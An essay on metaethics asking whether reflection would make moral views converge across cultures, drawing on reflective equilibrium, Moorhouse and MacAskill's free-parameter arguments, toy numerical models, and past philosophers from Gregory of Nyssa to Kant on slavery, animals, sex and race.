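# Would reflection lead people from very different cultures to the same moral views? The evidence and the limits of past philosophers as witnesses

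## The claim that reflection brings moral views together

Convergence on reflection is the idea that people who start with different moral views would come to hold nearly the same ones by thinking well about them. It matters to everyday ethics, where people want to know how far to trust a considered opinion over a first reaction. It also matters to metaethics, which asks what moral judgments are and whether any of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. A common reply is that much disagreement comes from ignorance, haste or self-interest and would fade if people knew more and thought longer. Nobody has tested this with people from every culture, so the evidence is indirect, and it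 usually comes from the record of past philosophers.

### A recent version of the argument

The post *moral ~realism* (the tilde means "roughly"), published in 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, defends a "convergent morality thesis". The thesis concerns extrapolated volitions, meaning what a mind would want once it had thought everything through. It holds that the extrapolated volitions of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds would approximately coincide with one another and with what the writer and readers would end up thinking good. The writer put the chance of this at about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years older, and called the figure "non-robust".

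The case begins with human beings and rests on three intuitions. First, people seem able to make moral progress predictably by reflecting, where progress means reaching answers and arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. Second, the writer is more inclined to move towards the view of a smart person who has thought long and hard about a topic than to expect that person to move towards the writer's, especially if the person already knows everything the writer would consider. Third, before giving someone control of the universe, the writer would mostly want to know whether that person would make a serious effort to discover what is right and then do it, and would care less about the person's current moral views. The writer finds these intuitions more convincing for morality than for taste in art, but less secure than for mathematics.

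None of the three intuitions is an observation of people who started with different moral views and came to agree. Someone who could persuade their earlier self has only had to satisfy that self's starting points, meaning the moral judgments and habits of reasoning a person has before reflecting. Two people could each do this for a lifetime and drift further apart. The intuition about smart people is closer to evidence of agreement because it involves two parties, but people tend to defer to those whose way of thinking they already recognise as good. A commenter on the 2024 post similarly objected that the intuitions show that humans share some moral assumptions and some method for improving on them, but that this overlap may be too small for convergence and could be explained by conformity anyway.

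The objection matters less than the writer's own qualification that the intuitions are stronger for people from similar cultures than for people from very distant ones. The writer mostly keeps the intuitions for distant cultures too, but says that the evidence there "mostly comes from looking at philosophers in the past". Those philosophers' societies differed significantly from the writer's own but also overlapped significantly with it, so the evidence about distant cultures comes largely from cultures that are not very distant.

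### Four claims and three ranges

Discussions of convergence slide between four claims:

- People already agree. Almost all ethicists, at least, accept that pain is bad and that parents should take care of their children. This is a claim about the present, and a survey can test it.
- Societies are growing more alike in their morals. This is a claim about history, and the usual exhibit is the decline of slavery.
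- Reflective people would agree. This is a claim about what would happen in conditions that few people, if any, have ever been in.
- What they would agree on is true.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. A thought experiment in the 2024 post shows how, although the writer uses it for another purpose. One society deeply values paperclips, and another deeply values staples. Both would probably come to forbid stealing, because a society that forbids it runs better whatever it is trying to produce. A survey would show that they agree about theft, but further reflection need never lead them to agree on whether to value paperclips or staples. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, suspect that much real agreement is like this. They describe the present moral consensus as largely instrumental, and they count it as weak evidence that people will converge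 on the correct moral view and act on it. Societies can also become more alike through trade or conquest, without anyone reflecting more.

Michael Smith makes three of the four claims within a few lines of *The Moral Problem* (1994), as Hassan (2019) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Smith starts with the historical claim that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, for example about slavery. He then infers that fully rational people would converge, and that the best explanation of the whole tendency is a set of moral truths on which people are converging. Evidence for the historical claim does not automatically support the other two, so each inference needs its own support.

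The blog essay *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what happens to people's values when they have to restate them within a new picture of the world. Values that start far apart might end up very similar, which the essay labels the "moral realism" end of the spectrum, or similar values might end up far apart, which it labels the "moral anti-realism" end. These labels are harmless unless they lead a reader to take evidence of agreement for evidence of truth. The 2024 post is more careful. It calls the convergence thesis an empirical analogue of realism and notes that realism does not strictly imply it.

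Claims of convergence also differ in whom they cover. Regional convergence would occur within a family of related cultures, and different families would reach different endpoints. Universal convergence would include people of all human cultures. The convergent morality thesis has the widest scope: it covers minds in general, including those of aliens.

The post's writer divides the possibilities differently, assuming that human morality has outgrown its origins in helping humans multiply. The writer gives a 40% chance that every human would end up with significantly different values, in which case the convergence people seem to see is local and "will fall away before the end". The writer gives 15% to many humans converging on something peculiar to humanity, and 45% to convergence that some alien minds would share. The 15% figure is low because that outcome requires human minds to be especially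 close to one another, which the writer considers a more complicated hypothesis than a single pattern across minds.

This list does not include regional convergence separately, but it fits the writer's report of being confident about similar cultures and less confident about more distant ones. The writer finds it relatively implausible that reflection would stop producing agreement somewhere between humans and alien minds. But it could also stop producing agreement between one human culture and another. Evidence from neighbouring cultures cannot rule this out, because regional and universal convergence both predict that neighbours will agree.

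### Disagreements that facts would settle, and others

Whether reflection would lead people to the same moral views depends on why they disagree now. Suppose two neighbours argue about the death penalty. One supports it because she believes it deters murderers, and the other opposes it because he believes it does not. If good evidence about deterrence would end the argument, they disagree about facts rather than values. Suppose two friends argue about eating meat. They agree about what animals feel, how farms treat them and what people need to eat to stay healthy, but one thinks it wrong to kill an animal for the pleasure of a meal and the other thinks it permissible. More facts may not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on the ones that seem relevant.

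Philosophers make the contrast more precise by imagining ideal conditions, in which people know all the facts, reason carefully and are free from distorting influences such as self-interest and prejudice. A moral disagreement that would survive these conditions is called fundamental, or "radical" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The dispute about the death penalty, as described, is not fundamental, but the dispute about meat might be. It would not be if it persists only because one of the friends is reasoning badly or is biased by a liking for steak.

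It is hard to establish how many real moral disagreements are fundamental. Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, accepts that some apparent moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts. People who treat the dead differently may differ only in their beliefs about what happens after death. But Enoch finds it overwhelmingly unlikely that correcting factual errors would remove every moral disagreement, or that a Nazi would join the human rights community just by learning about the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation. The ideal conditions for reflection are also imprecise. Many philosophers count the influence of emotion as a distortion, while others think emotions help people to see what matters, so the two groups would disagree about who is reasoning well.

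Philosophers are useful witnesses because they have training, time and some familiarity with one another's arguments, which presumably puts them closer to ideal conditions than any other real people. Some theorists therefore give special weight to disagreements that persist among philosophers, such as the one between utilitarians and Kantians over what makes an action right. Derek Parfit answered that people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time, and that it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

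### Mackie's argument, and why convergence matters to it

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Moral anti-realism is the denial of this, and it covers several positions. Some anti-realists hold that moral claims express attitudes, others that they are true only relative to a society's standards, and others that they are all false. J. L. Mackie, who held the last of these views, gave the best-known argument from disagreement in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). In the form in which Enoch reconstructs it, it runs:

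1. Moral opinions differ deeply and widely, between cultures and periods as well as within them.
2. The best explanation is that these opinions reflect cultures and ways of life. They do not reflect, with varying success, an objective moral reality.
3. Therefore moral opinions do not reflect such a reality.

Mackie's example was monogamy. He thought people approve of it mainly because they take part in a monogamous way of life, rather than the reverse. Scientists disagree too, but he attributed their disagreements to speculation based on inadequate evidence.

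The conclusion is about opinions, so a realist could accept it and still insist that there are moral truths nobody has access to. Few realists want to do this, since moral facts that no one can discover would be of little use. To use the argument against realism itself, the argument's defenders need a premise linking truth to discovery. David Wiggins supplied one: if something is true, it will "command convergence" under favourable circumstances. With this premise, realism predicts that people in ideal conditions would mostly agree, and many fundamental disagreements would count against it.

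Realists who accept the link therefore argue that existing disagreements come from ignorance, bias and self-interest, and that people freed from these would converge on reflection. They do not need agreement on everything. Hassan observes that one unresolvable dispute over whether to give 20% or 30% of a salary to charity would not refute realism.

Some realists deny that moral realism implies that rational and informed people would agree about morality. McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, argues that there is no reason to think it does, and that realists are committed only to trivial convergence claims, such as that people who believed all the moral truths would agree with one another. This position is coherent, because the existence of moral truths does not by itself determine who will find them. But if two communities applied the word "wrong" to very different actions,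 and would go on doing so after any amount of reflection, a realist would need to explain why we should think they are both talking about the same property. *Normative realism*, a paper on this question, treats it as especially pressing for moral and other evaluative words. The difficulty does not refute McGrath's view, but a realist who adopts it needs an account of what fixes the meaning of "wrong" that does not rely on convergence.

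Convergence would not prove realism. Mackie wrote that "intersubjectivity is not objectivity". Everyone might value the same things simply because valuing them is something people do. Bernard Williams thought that human beings might well converge on ethical views, but that even then it would be wrong to explain the convergence by the way things are. Hassan lists ways people can come to agree without anyone reasoning well. For instance, agreement may be worth having for its own sake, as when a football team needs everyone in the same colour but the choice of colour matters little.

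The realist Michael Huemer objects that anti-realists "can't have it both ways", because if divergence is evidence against realism, then convergence is evidence for it. Hassan denies the symmetry. Suppose someone thinks realism is as likely as not, and expects convergence with a probability of 90% if realism is true and 80% if it is false, since shared psychology and social pressure could produce it anyway. Convergence would then raise the probability of realism from 50% to about 53%, while a failure to converge would lower it to about 33%. So convergence is evidence for realism, as Huemer says, but Hassan is right that it can be much weaker than the evidence divergence provides against realism. However, Hassan confines the argument to ordinary people, and is only guardedly sceptical about what agreement among moral philosophers would show.

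An anti-realist can thus expect convergence, and a realist can doubt it. Evidence can help show how reflection affects the moral views of people from different cultures, whichever side is right about moral truth.

### From some philosophers to everyone

The inference from "the philosophers I have read seem to improve by reflecting" to "everyone would converge" passes through at least these steps:

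1. The philosophers a reader knows seem to have improved their moral views by reflecting.
2. They did improve, and did not merely move towards opinions that the reader already held.
3. Reflection caused the change, and teachers, public opinion or self-interest did not.
4. In improving, they came closer to one another. Someone can do better by their own standards without approaching anybody else.
5. The philosophers whose books survived and found readers are a fair sample of the people who reflected seriously in those societies.
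6. What happened in societies that resemble the reader's, or helped to form it, would also happen in societies with little or no connection to it.
7. Other people, given the time and the knowledge, would reflect as philosophers do and with the same result.
8. The movement continues until views nearly coincide, and does not stall or reverse at some later stage of reflection.
9. Therefore people of all human cultures would converge on reflection.

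## How reflection could unite moral views or drive them apart

Two of the steps in the argument from some philosophers to everyone concern reflection: people's views have to move closer together as people improve, and they have to keep doing so until they nearly coincide. Whether this would happen depends on how people reflect. The best-known account is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. The American philosopher John Rawls named it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Philosophers who propose a principle, test it on examples and then revise either the principle or their judgments about the examples are usually using this method, even if they never mention it.

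### One clash and two ways to settle it

Suppose two sisters who grew up in the same home start with the same moral judgments. They think grown children should obey their parents on serious family matters, people should help a stranger in grave need if they can, and nobody's suffering counts for less because of who they are. Their parents tell them to spend their joint savings on a large party for their grandfather's eightieth birthday. The same money would pay for an operation that a stranger's child needs and cannot otherwise get.

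A university course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), gives the opening steps as a recipe, which the sisters could follow like this:

1. They list their initial moral judgments.
2. They filter the list and keep their considered judgments, meaning those they made when they were well informed, calm and had nothing to gain from the answer. The younger sister once decided during a quarrel with her father that parents deserve nothing, so that judgment goes.
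3. They propose a principle that would account for the judgments they have kept. They try equal concern, on which everyone's interests count equally. It fits what they think about strangers and suffering.
4. They check the principle against cases. By equal concern they should pay for the operation, but by their judgment about parents they should pay for the party.
5. They revise the principle or the judgment, and go on until everything fits.

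The elder sister keeps the principle and decides that children should obey their parents because parents know more, a reason that no longer applies once the children grow up. She thinks she still owes her parents gratitude and attention, but that their wishes do not outweigh a stranger's greater need. The younger sister keeps the judgment and decides that equal concern is a rule for judges, officials and others who must choose between strangers, while being a daughter brings further duties. She compares these duties to a promise, since keeping a promise to a friend does not mean treating strangers as less important.

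Both sisters know the same facts, neither contradicts herself, and each has a principle that fits her judgments. They may also move further apart. Suppose they next consider a mother who can save either her own child or two other children. The younger sister can already explain why the mother may save her own. The elder has to condemn that choice or defend it some other way, perhaps by arguing that the world goes better when parents love their own children most. Her answer will affect how she judges the next case.

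Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, list four things a person can do when a principle clashes with an intuition about a case: ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or tolerate a looser fit. They imagine two characters who start from the same place and consider the same cases but choose different options, and they say that both apply the method correctly. In their computer model of many such reasoners, every reasoner was certain to reach an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly hard for a community to end up with only a few different equilibria. Shared intuitions, the same starting principles and similar ways of handling conflicts all limited the spread, but the reasoners could still diverge.

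Baumgaertner and Lassiter made choices that favoured the method, so they expect real people working alone to do no better than the simulated reasoners. Those reasoners never spoke to one another and had none of the background theories that philosophers bring to an argument, so the result is most informative about people who reflect separately. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that when a real community does reach a shared equilibrium, interaction between its members probably helped. If they are right, agreement among philosophers who have read one another is poor evidence about what people would conclude independently.

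The sisters could also talk to each other. In his defence of the method, as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon recommends that people who reach different equilibria go back to the point where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. The elder sister might realise that she never considered promises, and change her mind. Or she might consider them and find them a bad analogy, since people choose to make promises but don't choose their parents. Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views might be equally justified.

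Rawls went further and allowed that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, because the course of the reflection could affect where it ended. Even professional philosophers' judgments can depend on the order in which they consider cases. So the forum post *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* separates the question of whether some series of arguments would lead everybody to the same views from the question of whether it is the only series they would accept. If people would have accepted other arguments just as readily and reached different views, their agreement partly reflects which arguments they happened to hear.

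Whether reflection brings people together also depends on how much they can change their minds. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match her initial judgments and makes only minor corrections. If everyone did this, people from distant cultures would mostly end up with tidier versions of the views they grew up with. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, a person considers as many plausible principles as she can, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant theory, such as psychology or economics. She may give up any of her initial judgments and might even undergo something like a conversion. This makes it possible for people from distant cultures to agree, but it also gives people who start with similar views more room to diverge.

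Even the filter in the second step can affect the outcome. Rawls suggested discarding judgments in which a person has little confidence. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone on the far right who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but is unsure about both. If he discards the judgments he is unsure about, he loses the ones most likely to bring his views closer to other people's.

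Some moral realists explain existing disagreement by saying that the people who disagree have not used reflective equilibrium. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, argues that this explanation works only if the method produces convergence, which it probably does not. It adds that convergence only in idealised conditions would not give actual people the access to moral facts that these realists want to preserve. The sisters' case gives the first point limited support by showing that the method alone does not guarantee agreement, so anyone who expects agreement has to say what else would bring it about.

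### What could bring views together

Correcting factual errors is the least controversial way reflection might unite moral views, since it would settle disputes such as whether the death penalty deters murderers. It can unite people however much their societies differ in beliefs, values and practices. For example, anyone in any society who learns that bacteria cause disease loses a reason to punish neighbours for cursing the sick. But correcting errors works only where people already care about the same thing.

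Better understanding can bring people's moral views closer together or move them further apart. *Science-informed normativity* imagines an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The egoist now has a reason to care about future people who are only partly her, which brings her closer to the utilitarian. The essay then imagines two people who share the same value: both make sacrifices to avoid coercing anyone. Both come to see a mind as a collection of parts that want different things. One still uses guilt to force herself to do her duty, while the other decides that this is also coercion and does less of it, so they end up further apart than they began.

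Demands of consistency might do more to unite moral views. Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), compared reasoning to an escalator, because someone who takes the first step may travel further than she intended. A person who wants to justify an action to her group has to offer reasons that others could accept, not just say that it is good for her. In doing so, she treats her own interests as one set among many. She can then notice that her group is also one among many, and that "it is good for us" is no better as a reason than "it is good for me". Singer thought this reasoning leads to equal consideration for the interests of every being that can suffer.

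People in every culture give one another reasons, so all of them should be able to take the first step, but it is less clear that they would all reach the same conclusion. The younger sister can consistently say that everyone should give special weight to their own parents, because this rule makes no exception for her. But the rule does not require equal concern. To get there, Singer needs the further premise that kinship is not in itself a morally relevant difference, which people from cultures that put great weight on family may reject. Consistency rules out some views, and a shared preference for simple principles would rule out more, but neither will settle the sisters' disagreement unless they also agree on what counts as a relevant difference and how much simplicity matters.

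Shared human psychology could produce some of this agreement. Almost everyone dislikes pain, loves some other people, resents being cheated and feels grateful for help. These tendencies should exist in every human culture, though there is no reason to expect them in beings other than humans. But people already have them and still disagree. Reflection could unite people through their shared psychology only if it gave that psychology more influence over their views and local upbringing less.

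Reflection might also drive people's moral views apart. Singer argues that people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley because humans evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters, and that this reaction has no moral significance. Someone who accepts this argument gives up a judgment that many people share because of their common evolutionary history, and may replace it with a principle that most of them find repugnant. Singer's two arguments can therefore work against each other, because the more shared instincts people are willing to overrule, the fewer are left to keep their views similar.

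### What cooperation dictates and what it leaves open

People in every society have to raise children, settle quarrels, share work and stop some members from living off the rest. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), argued that when a society neglects a group's interests, the group's discontent creates pressure to take those interests into account. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), argued that moral thinking evolved partly to help people recognise and respond to opportunities for cooperation. On their view, some ordinary moral beliefs are true because they fit the facts about how people can cooperate. Such pressures should arise wherever people live together, although the solutions may vary with the problem. Herders, whose animals are easy to steal, may need different rules from farmers.

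The society that values paperclips and the one that values staples might agree on more than theft. Both might develop something like utilitarian instincts about dividing resources, because waste would leave them with less of what they want. But even after a thousand years of reflection, they might have the same property laws and still disagree about what property should be used for.

Human morality may likewise mix rules that cooperation requires with values that it leaves open. The need to cooperate explains why every society has some way of caring for children and old people, but it doesn't settle whether a grown woman should let her parents decide how she spends her savings, since societies can function with either rule. Even if people have come to value things such as honesty and kindness for their own sake, it is an open question whether they would all do so on reflection.

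Cooperation also leaves open who should benefit. Railton's mechanism depends on neglected people being able to make trouble, so it is more promising for workers than for animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many past gains came when groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves, which chickens cannot do. Two societies could therefore face the same pressures, respond to them equally well and still treat animals very differently.

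A society can drop a rule because the rule causes unrest, without anyone having thought well about morality. Such a change counts as convergence on reflection only if people stand by it after thinking about it, preferably for some reason other than the unrest.

Moral truth could unite the widest range of thinkers. If there are moral facts and people can discover them, people of every culture should tend towards the same views, as they do in arithmetic, and so should any aliens who reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for other views, or that the value of an experience might be part of the experience, so that anyone who has it is inclined to believe it is good. Even if people came to believe the truth, they might not act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct view would probably strike most people as strange,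 and that people might then ignore it or prefer not to find out about it.

### What could drive views apart

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain as other people do, except for any he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the man makes no mistake in his reasoning if he really has this pattern of concern, knows all the facts and is perfectly consistent. He is one of several "ideally coherent eccentrics", another of whom lives only to make other people suffer.

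Such people are harder to imagine than they first seem. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he will spend Tuesday regretting what he arranged on Monday. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's observation that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure that the Tuesday one suffers. That does not look like a coherent outlook. He avoids this conflict if he remains unconcerned about his agony while it is happening, but then what he feels may not be agony in the ordinary sense.

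If even one of these eccentrics is possible, facts and consistency are not enough to unite all possible minds. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks careful reasoning alone would unite them. It is a smaller problem for the claim that all human beings would converge, because no known culture is indifferent to what happens on Tuesdays. The examples do show that a person can reason faultlessly from unusual starting points and keep them. Only evidence about actual cultures can settle whether their starting points differ in ways that would last.

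Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect divergence even among people who start out alike. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so present agreement may only show how little they have reflected. They picture reflection as an "at least partially random walk in a space of views". The sisters' choice between the principle and the judgment is the kind of step this picture requires, since nothing in the method determined which one each sister would choose.

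The random-walk argument is weaker if people do not choose their steps independently. Two walkers with the same map may stay together for 100 miles, even if the map is wrong. People who read the same books and answer the same objections are like these walkers, but people in societies with no contact are not. The argument therefore counts more against universal convergence than against agreement within a single tradition.

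Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if there are no moral truths to find, ethics has too many "free parameters", or questions that people could answer in many ways without error. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it and what kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently. People who are not utilitarians also have to decide what else is valuable and how much of one good to give up for another. Moorhouse and MacAskill call shared human preferences "extremely underpowered" for producing agreement on such questions, and compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

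This test is demanding because Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to want the same long-term future, when technology could satisfy very exact preferences. Convergence on reflection requires less agreement. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best possible experience can agree about slavery, torture and the stranger's child, and most people would say that their moral views had converged. The needle-in-the-haystack argument is therefore a weaker objection to the ordinary claim of convergence than to the one they examine.

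Their free parameters of idealisation matter more here. By idealisation they mean the imagined improvement of a person's views through reflection. People have to decide how to resolve conflicts between their preferences, whether to care about consistency at all, how to weigh intuitions against simple theories, which arguments are persuasive, and how far from their present views they are willing to go. These decisions come at the start of reflection and affect everything that follows. The two sisters differed on only one of these choices.

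People may also learn their answers from their culture. Teachers in one society may praise a student who follows an argument to a shocking conclusion, while teachers in another may treat the conclusion as proof that the student has gone wrong. Thinkers within each society could then agree with one another more and more, a pattern we can call regional convergence. Their agreement would come partly from a shared way of reflecting, and thinkers in the other society would have no reason to reach the same views.

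### Three toy models

A numerical example makes the difference between these possibilities clearer. In the example, moral views lie on a line, and two people start 10 units apart and reflect in rounds. The numbers are invented and don't measure how fast people really change their minds, but they help identify which observations would count for or against each possibility.

In the first model, each round of reflection removes 10% of the gap. A gap of 10 falls to 9 after one round, 8.1 after two, and about 1.2 after 20 (10 × 0.9²⁰). If this holds for any two people, whatever their cultures, the result is universal convergence.

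In the second model, each person moves one unit to the left or right every round, at random and independently of the other. The average of the squared gap after *n* rounds is 100 + 2*n*, because each person's steps add one to it every round. The typical gap, which is the square root of that average, is about 12 after 20 rounds and 46 after 1,000. After 1,000 rounds the starting points hardly matter, since two people who began with identical views would typically be about 45 apart. Although the typical gap grows, about 44% of pairs would be closer after 20 rounds than when they started, so an observer who followed a few pairs for a short time could easily get the impression that reflection unites people.

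In the third model, each culture has its own resting point, and in each round its members move a tenth of the way towards it. Two members of one culture who start 10 apart are about 1.2 apart after 20 rounds. If they instead belong to different cultures, whose resting points are also 10 apart and in the same order on the line as the two people, each moves towards a different resting point and the gap between them stays at 10.

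| Model | Gap at the start | After 20 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap shrinks 10% a round | 10 | 1.2 | about 0 |
| Independent random steps | 10 | 12 (typical) | 46 (typical) |
| Own resting points, same culture | 10 | 1.2 | about 0 |
| Own resting points, different cultures | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first and third models give exactly the same figures for two people from one culture, so someone who observes only her own culture will see disagreements shrink at the same rate whether there is one resting point for humanity or a hundred. Studying another thousand thinkers from that culture can make her much surer that reflection unites people there, but it won't help her tell which of the two models is true.

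Studying two people from different cultures would help her if she followed them for long enough. If their resting points were 4 units apart, the gap between them would fall from 10 to about 4.7 in 20 rounds. This would look like strong progress towards agreement, but the gap would then level off near 4. If the resting points were 30 apart, reflection would widen the gap from 10 to about 28 over the same 20 rounds.

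Real reflection probably combines a pull towards a common view with some random movement. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards one common point each round and also takes a random step of one unit, the typical gap between two people settles at about 3.2 units, however long they continue. So even a modest pull prevents the indefinite drift that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, although it does not produce complete agreement. Their pessimism depends on the pull being absent or too weak to bring views as close together as they require.

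People's views can also stay fairly close without any pull toward the same conclusion. If two random walkers have the same teachers and read the same books, they might step in the same direction in 95 rounds out of 100. The typical gap between them after 1,000 rounds is then about 17 instead of 46. To tell whether reflection is leading people to the same views or a shared education is keeping them close, an observer needs people who began in different places and did not learn their arguments from one another.

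## What past philosophers agreed and disagreed about

Most of the philosophers whom readers in Europe and North America know best studied the Greeks, the Bible or both, and many responded to one another, so their views did not develop independently. They still disagreed about much, and a few came to condemn practices that almost everybody around them accepted. Their writings can therefore show whether reflection moved some people towards views that are now common, at least within one group of related cultures.

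A reader today who accepts a past philosopher's premises as well as the conclusion would probably agree with that philosopher about other questions too. If they share only the conclusion, they may be like the societies that value paperclips and staples, which agree about theft and little else.

### Conclusions that many readers now share

Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now central Turkey, gave a series of sermons on the biblical book of Ecclesiastes in the late fourth century. The fourth sermon discusses a verse whose speaker boasts of buying slaves. Slavery was legal throughout the Roman Empire, and Christian writers who discussed it usually told masters to be kind and slaves to obey, but Gregory objected to owning people at all. Hart (2009) writes in *The ‘Whole Humanity’* that no other surviving ancient text, whether Christian, Jewish or pagan, condemns slavery so fiercely and unequivocally.

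Gregory of Nyssa gives several arguments against slavery (*Gregory of Nyssa*, Early Church Texts, translated by Andrew Maguire). He says that God gave human beings authority over animals but not over each other, so a slaveholder treats people like cattle. He argues that nobody could afford to buy a human being, because human beings bear the image of God and rule the earth, so the price would have to cover the whole earth as well. He adds that God does not enslave free people, and that no master has more authority than God. He also points out that a master's only proof of ownership is a contract, which moths might eat, and that master and slave breathe the same air, feel the same joys and fears, fall ill, die and turn to the same dust.

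A reader who does not believe in God can accept the comparison between master and slave but not much else in Gregory's sermon. In *Slavery criticism in the ‘Homily IV on the Ecclesiastes’*, Bergadá (1990) finds one argument that relies on natural reason alone: nobody can own an equal of the same species. It is also unclear how much of the modern conclusion Gregory reached. Huffmaster (2019) points out that he neither calls for abolition nor orders his listeners to free their slaves immediately, and scholars disagree about whether he meant the sermon to be abolitionist. He plainly thought slaveholding was sinful arrogance, but he may not have thought the law should forbid it.

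Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, used a different argument to extend moral concern to animals. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that the number of a creature's legs is as poor a reason for abandoning it to a tormentor as the colour of a person's skin. He added that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, and that what matters is whether a creature can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. Many readers today accept this premise and agree with Bentham about cruelty, but fewer notice that he defends eating meat in the same footnote. He thought that animals do not dread their deaths in advance and that a butcher usually kills them less painfully than nature would. Someone who shares his premise but knows about factory farms might reach the opposite conclusion about eating meat.

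Gregory and Bentham both look like early supporters of modern morality, but their arguments conflict. Gregory defends slaves by placing all human beings above "irrational creatures", which he thinks God put under human control. Bentham denies that being irrational makes a creature's suffering less important. They would probably both condemn slavery but disagree about what people owe to cattle.

Bentham's essay on homosexuality, written in about 1785, is better evidence that reasoning can take someone beyond the opinions of their society. England was still hanging men for having sex with other men. Bentham observed that these acts gave pleasure to willing participants, and then looked for harm to anyone else. He rejected the claims that they weakened men, reduced the population and left women without husbands. If a concern for population justified burning these men, he wrote, it would also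 justify roasting monks over a slow fire. The only remaining reason for punishment was other people's disgust, which he argued could equally justify punishing heretics. He said he had spent years looking for a good reason for the severity of the law and had found none.

Most readers today would accept Bentham's argument and his conclusion about punishment, but not his description of the taste itself as perverted. His distaste makes him a more convincing witness, because it suggests he was not simply defending something he already liked. But he never published the essay, which first appeared in print in 1978, so even a famous philosopher's reflections could have little effect on what others thought.

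John Stuart Mill did publish his unpopular view that women should be equal to men. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he argued that men's power over women began with physical strength and that no society had adopted it after comparing it with equality. He thought nobody could know what women were naturally capable of, because people had only seen them under men's control. If women really could not do certain jobs, he argued, laws would not be needed to keep them out. He also argued that equality would give society many more talented people to choose from and stop boys from growing up believing they were superior to half of humanity.

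Readers today can accept nearly all of these premises, though many would reject Mill's expectation that a woman who married would generally choose running a household as her occupation. In his autobiography, Mill lists the equality of the sexes among his earliest political conclusions. This suggests that he reasoned his way to it, especially since his father had argued in print that women did not need the vote. But Mill grew up among Bentham's followers, so he and Bentham are not independent witnesses.

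### Conclusions that most readers now reject

These four cases may be famous partly because readers now like their conclusions. The same tradition contains many arguments that reach bad conclusions, including some by the same people. In each of those arguments, the philosopher may have reasoned poorly, never applied his own principles to the question, or reasoned well from different starting points.

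Aristotle defended slavery in the first book of the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC. He had heard the case against it, since he reports that some people thought slavery unjust because it rested on force rather than nature. He replied that some human beings can follow reasons others give them but cannot deliberate for themselves, and that they are better off with a master. He admitted that this did not describe everyone enslaved in war. Later in the *Politics* he recommends promising slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if a slave needs a master for his own good.

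No group of people lacks the ability to deliberate, and if Aristotle had learned this, he would have lost his main reason for thinking that anyone was a slave by nature. He also had an interest in the answer, since he owned slaves and remarked that masters could do without them only if looms could weave by themselves. But correcting the facts would leave his principle that people with better judgment should rule those with worse judgment, for the benefit of both. Most people today apply something like this principle to children but not to adults. We can't tell from the text whether Aristotle would have come to limit it in the same way, which would depend on his starting points.

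It is easier to see where Immanuel Kant went wrong about race. In *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764), he dismissed a remark by an African carpenter because the man was black from head to foot. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that every rational being has a dignity beyond any price, but in 1788 he published another ranking of the races. He already had a principle that condemned treating some races as inferior, and he failed to apply it. He may have applied it later. *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) attacks European conquest and the slavery on the Caribbean sugar islands, and the Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld has argued that he changed his mind about race in the 1790s, although others doubt it.

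Kant's sexual morality is a harder case for anyone who expects convergence, because he did apply his principles to it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that people who masturbate use themselves merely as a means to satisfy an animal impulse, and so violate the humanity in their own person. He condemned sex between people of the same sex without exception. He also assumed that the natural purpose of sex is reproduction. Many readers accept that people should not use each other merely as means, but reject what Kant thought this implied.

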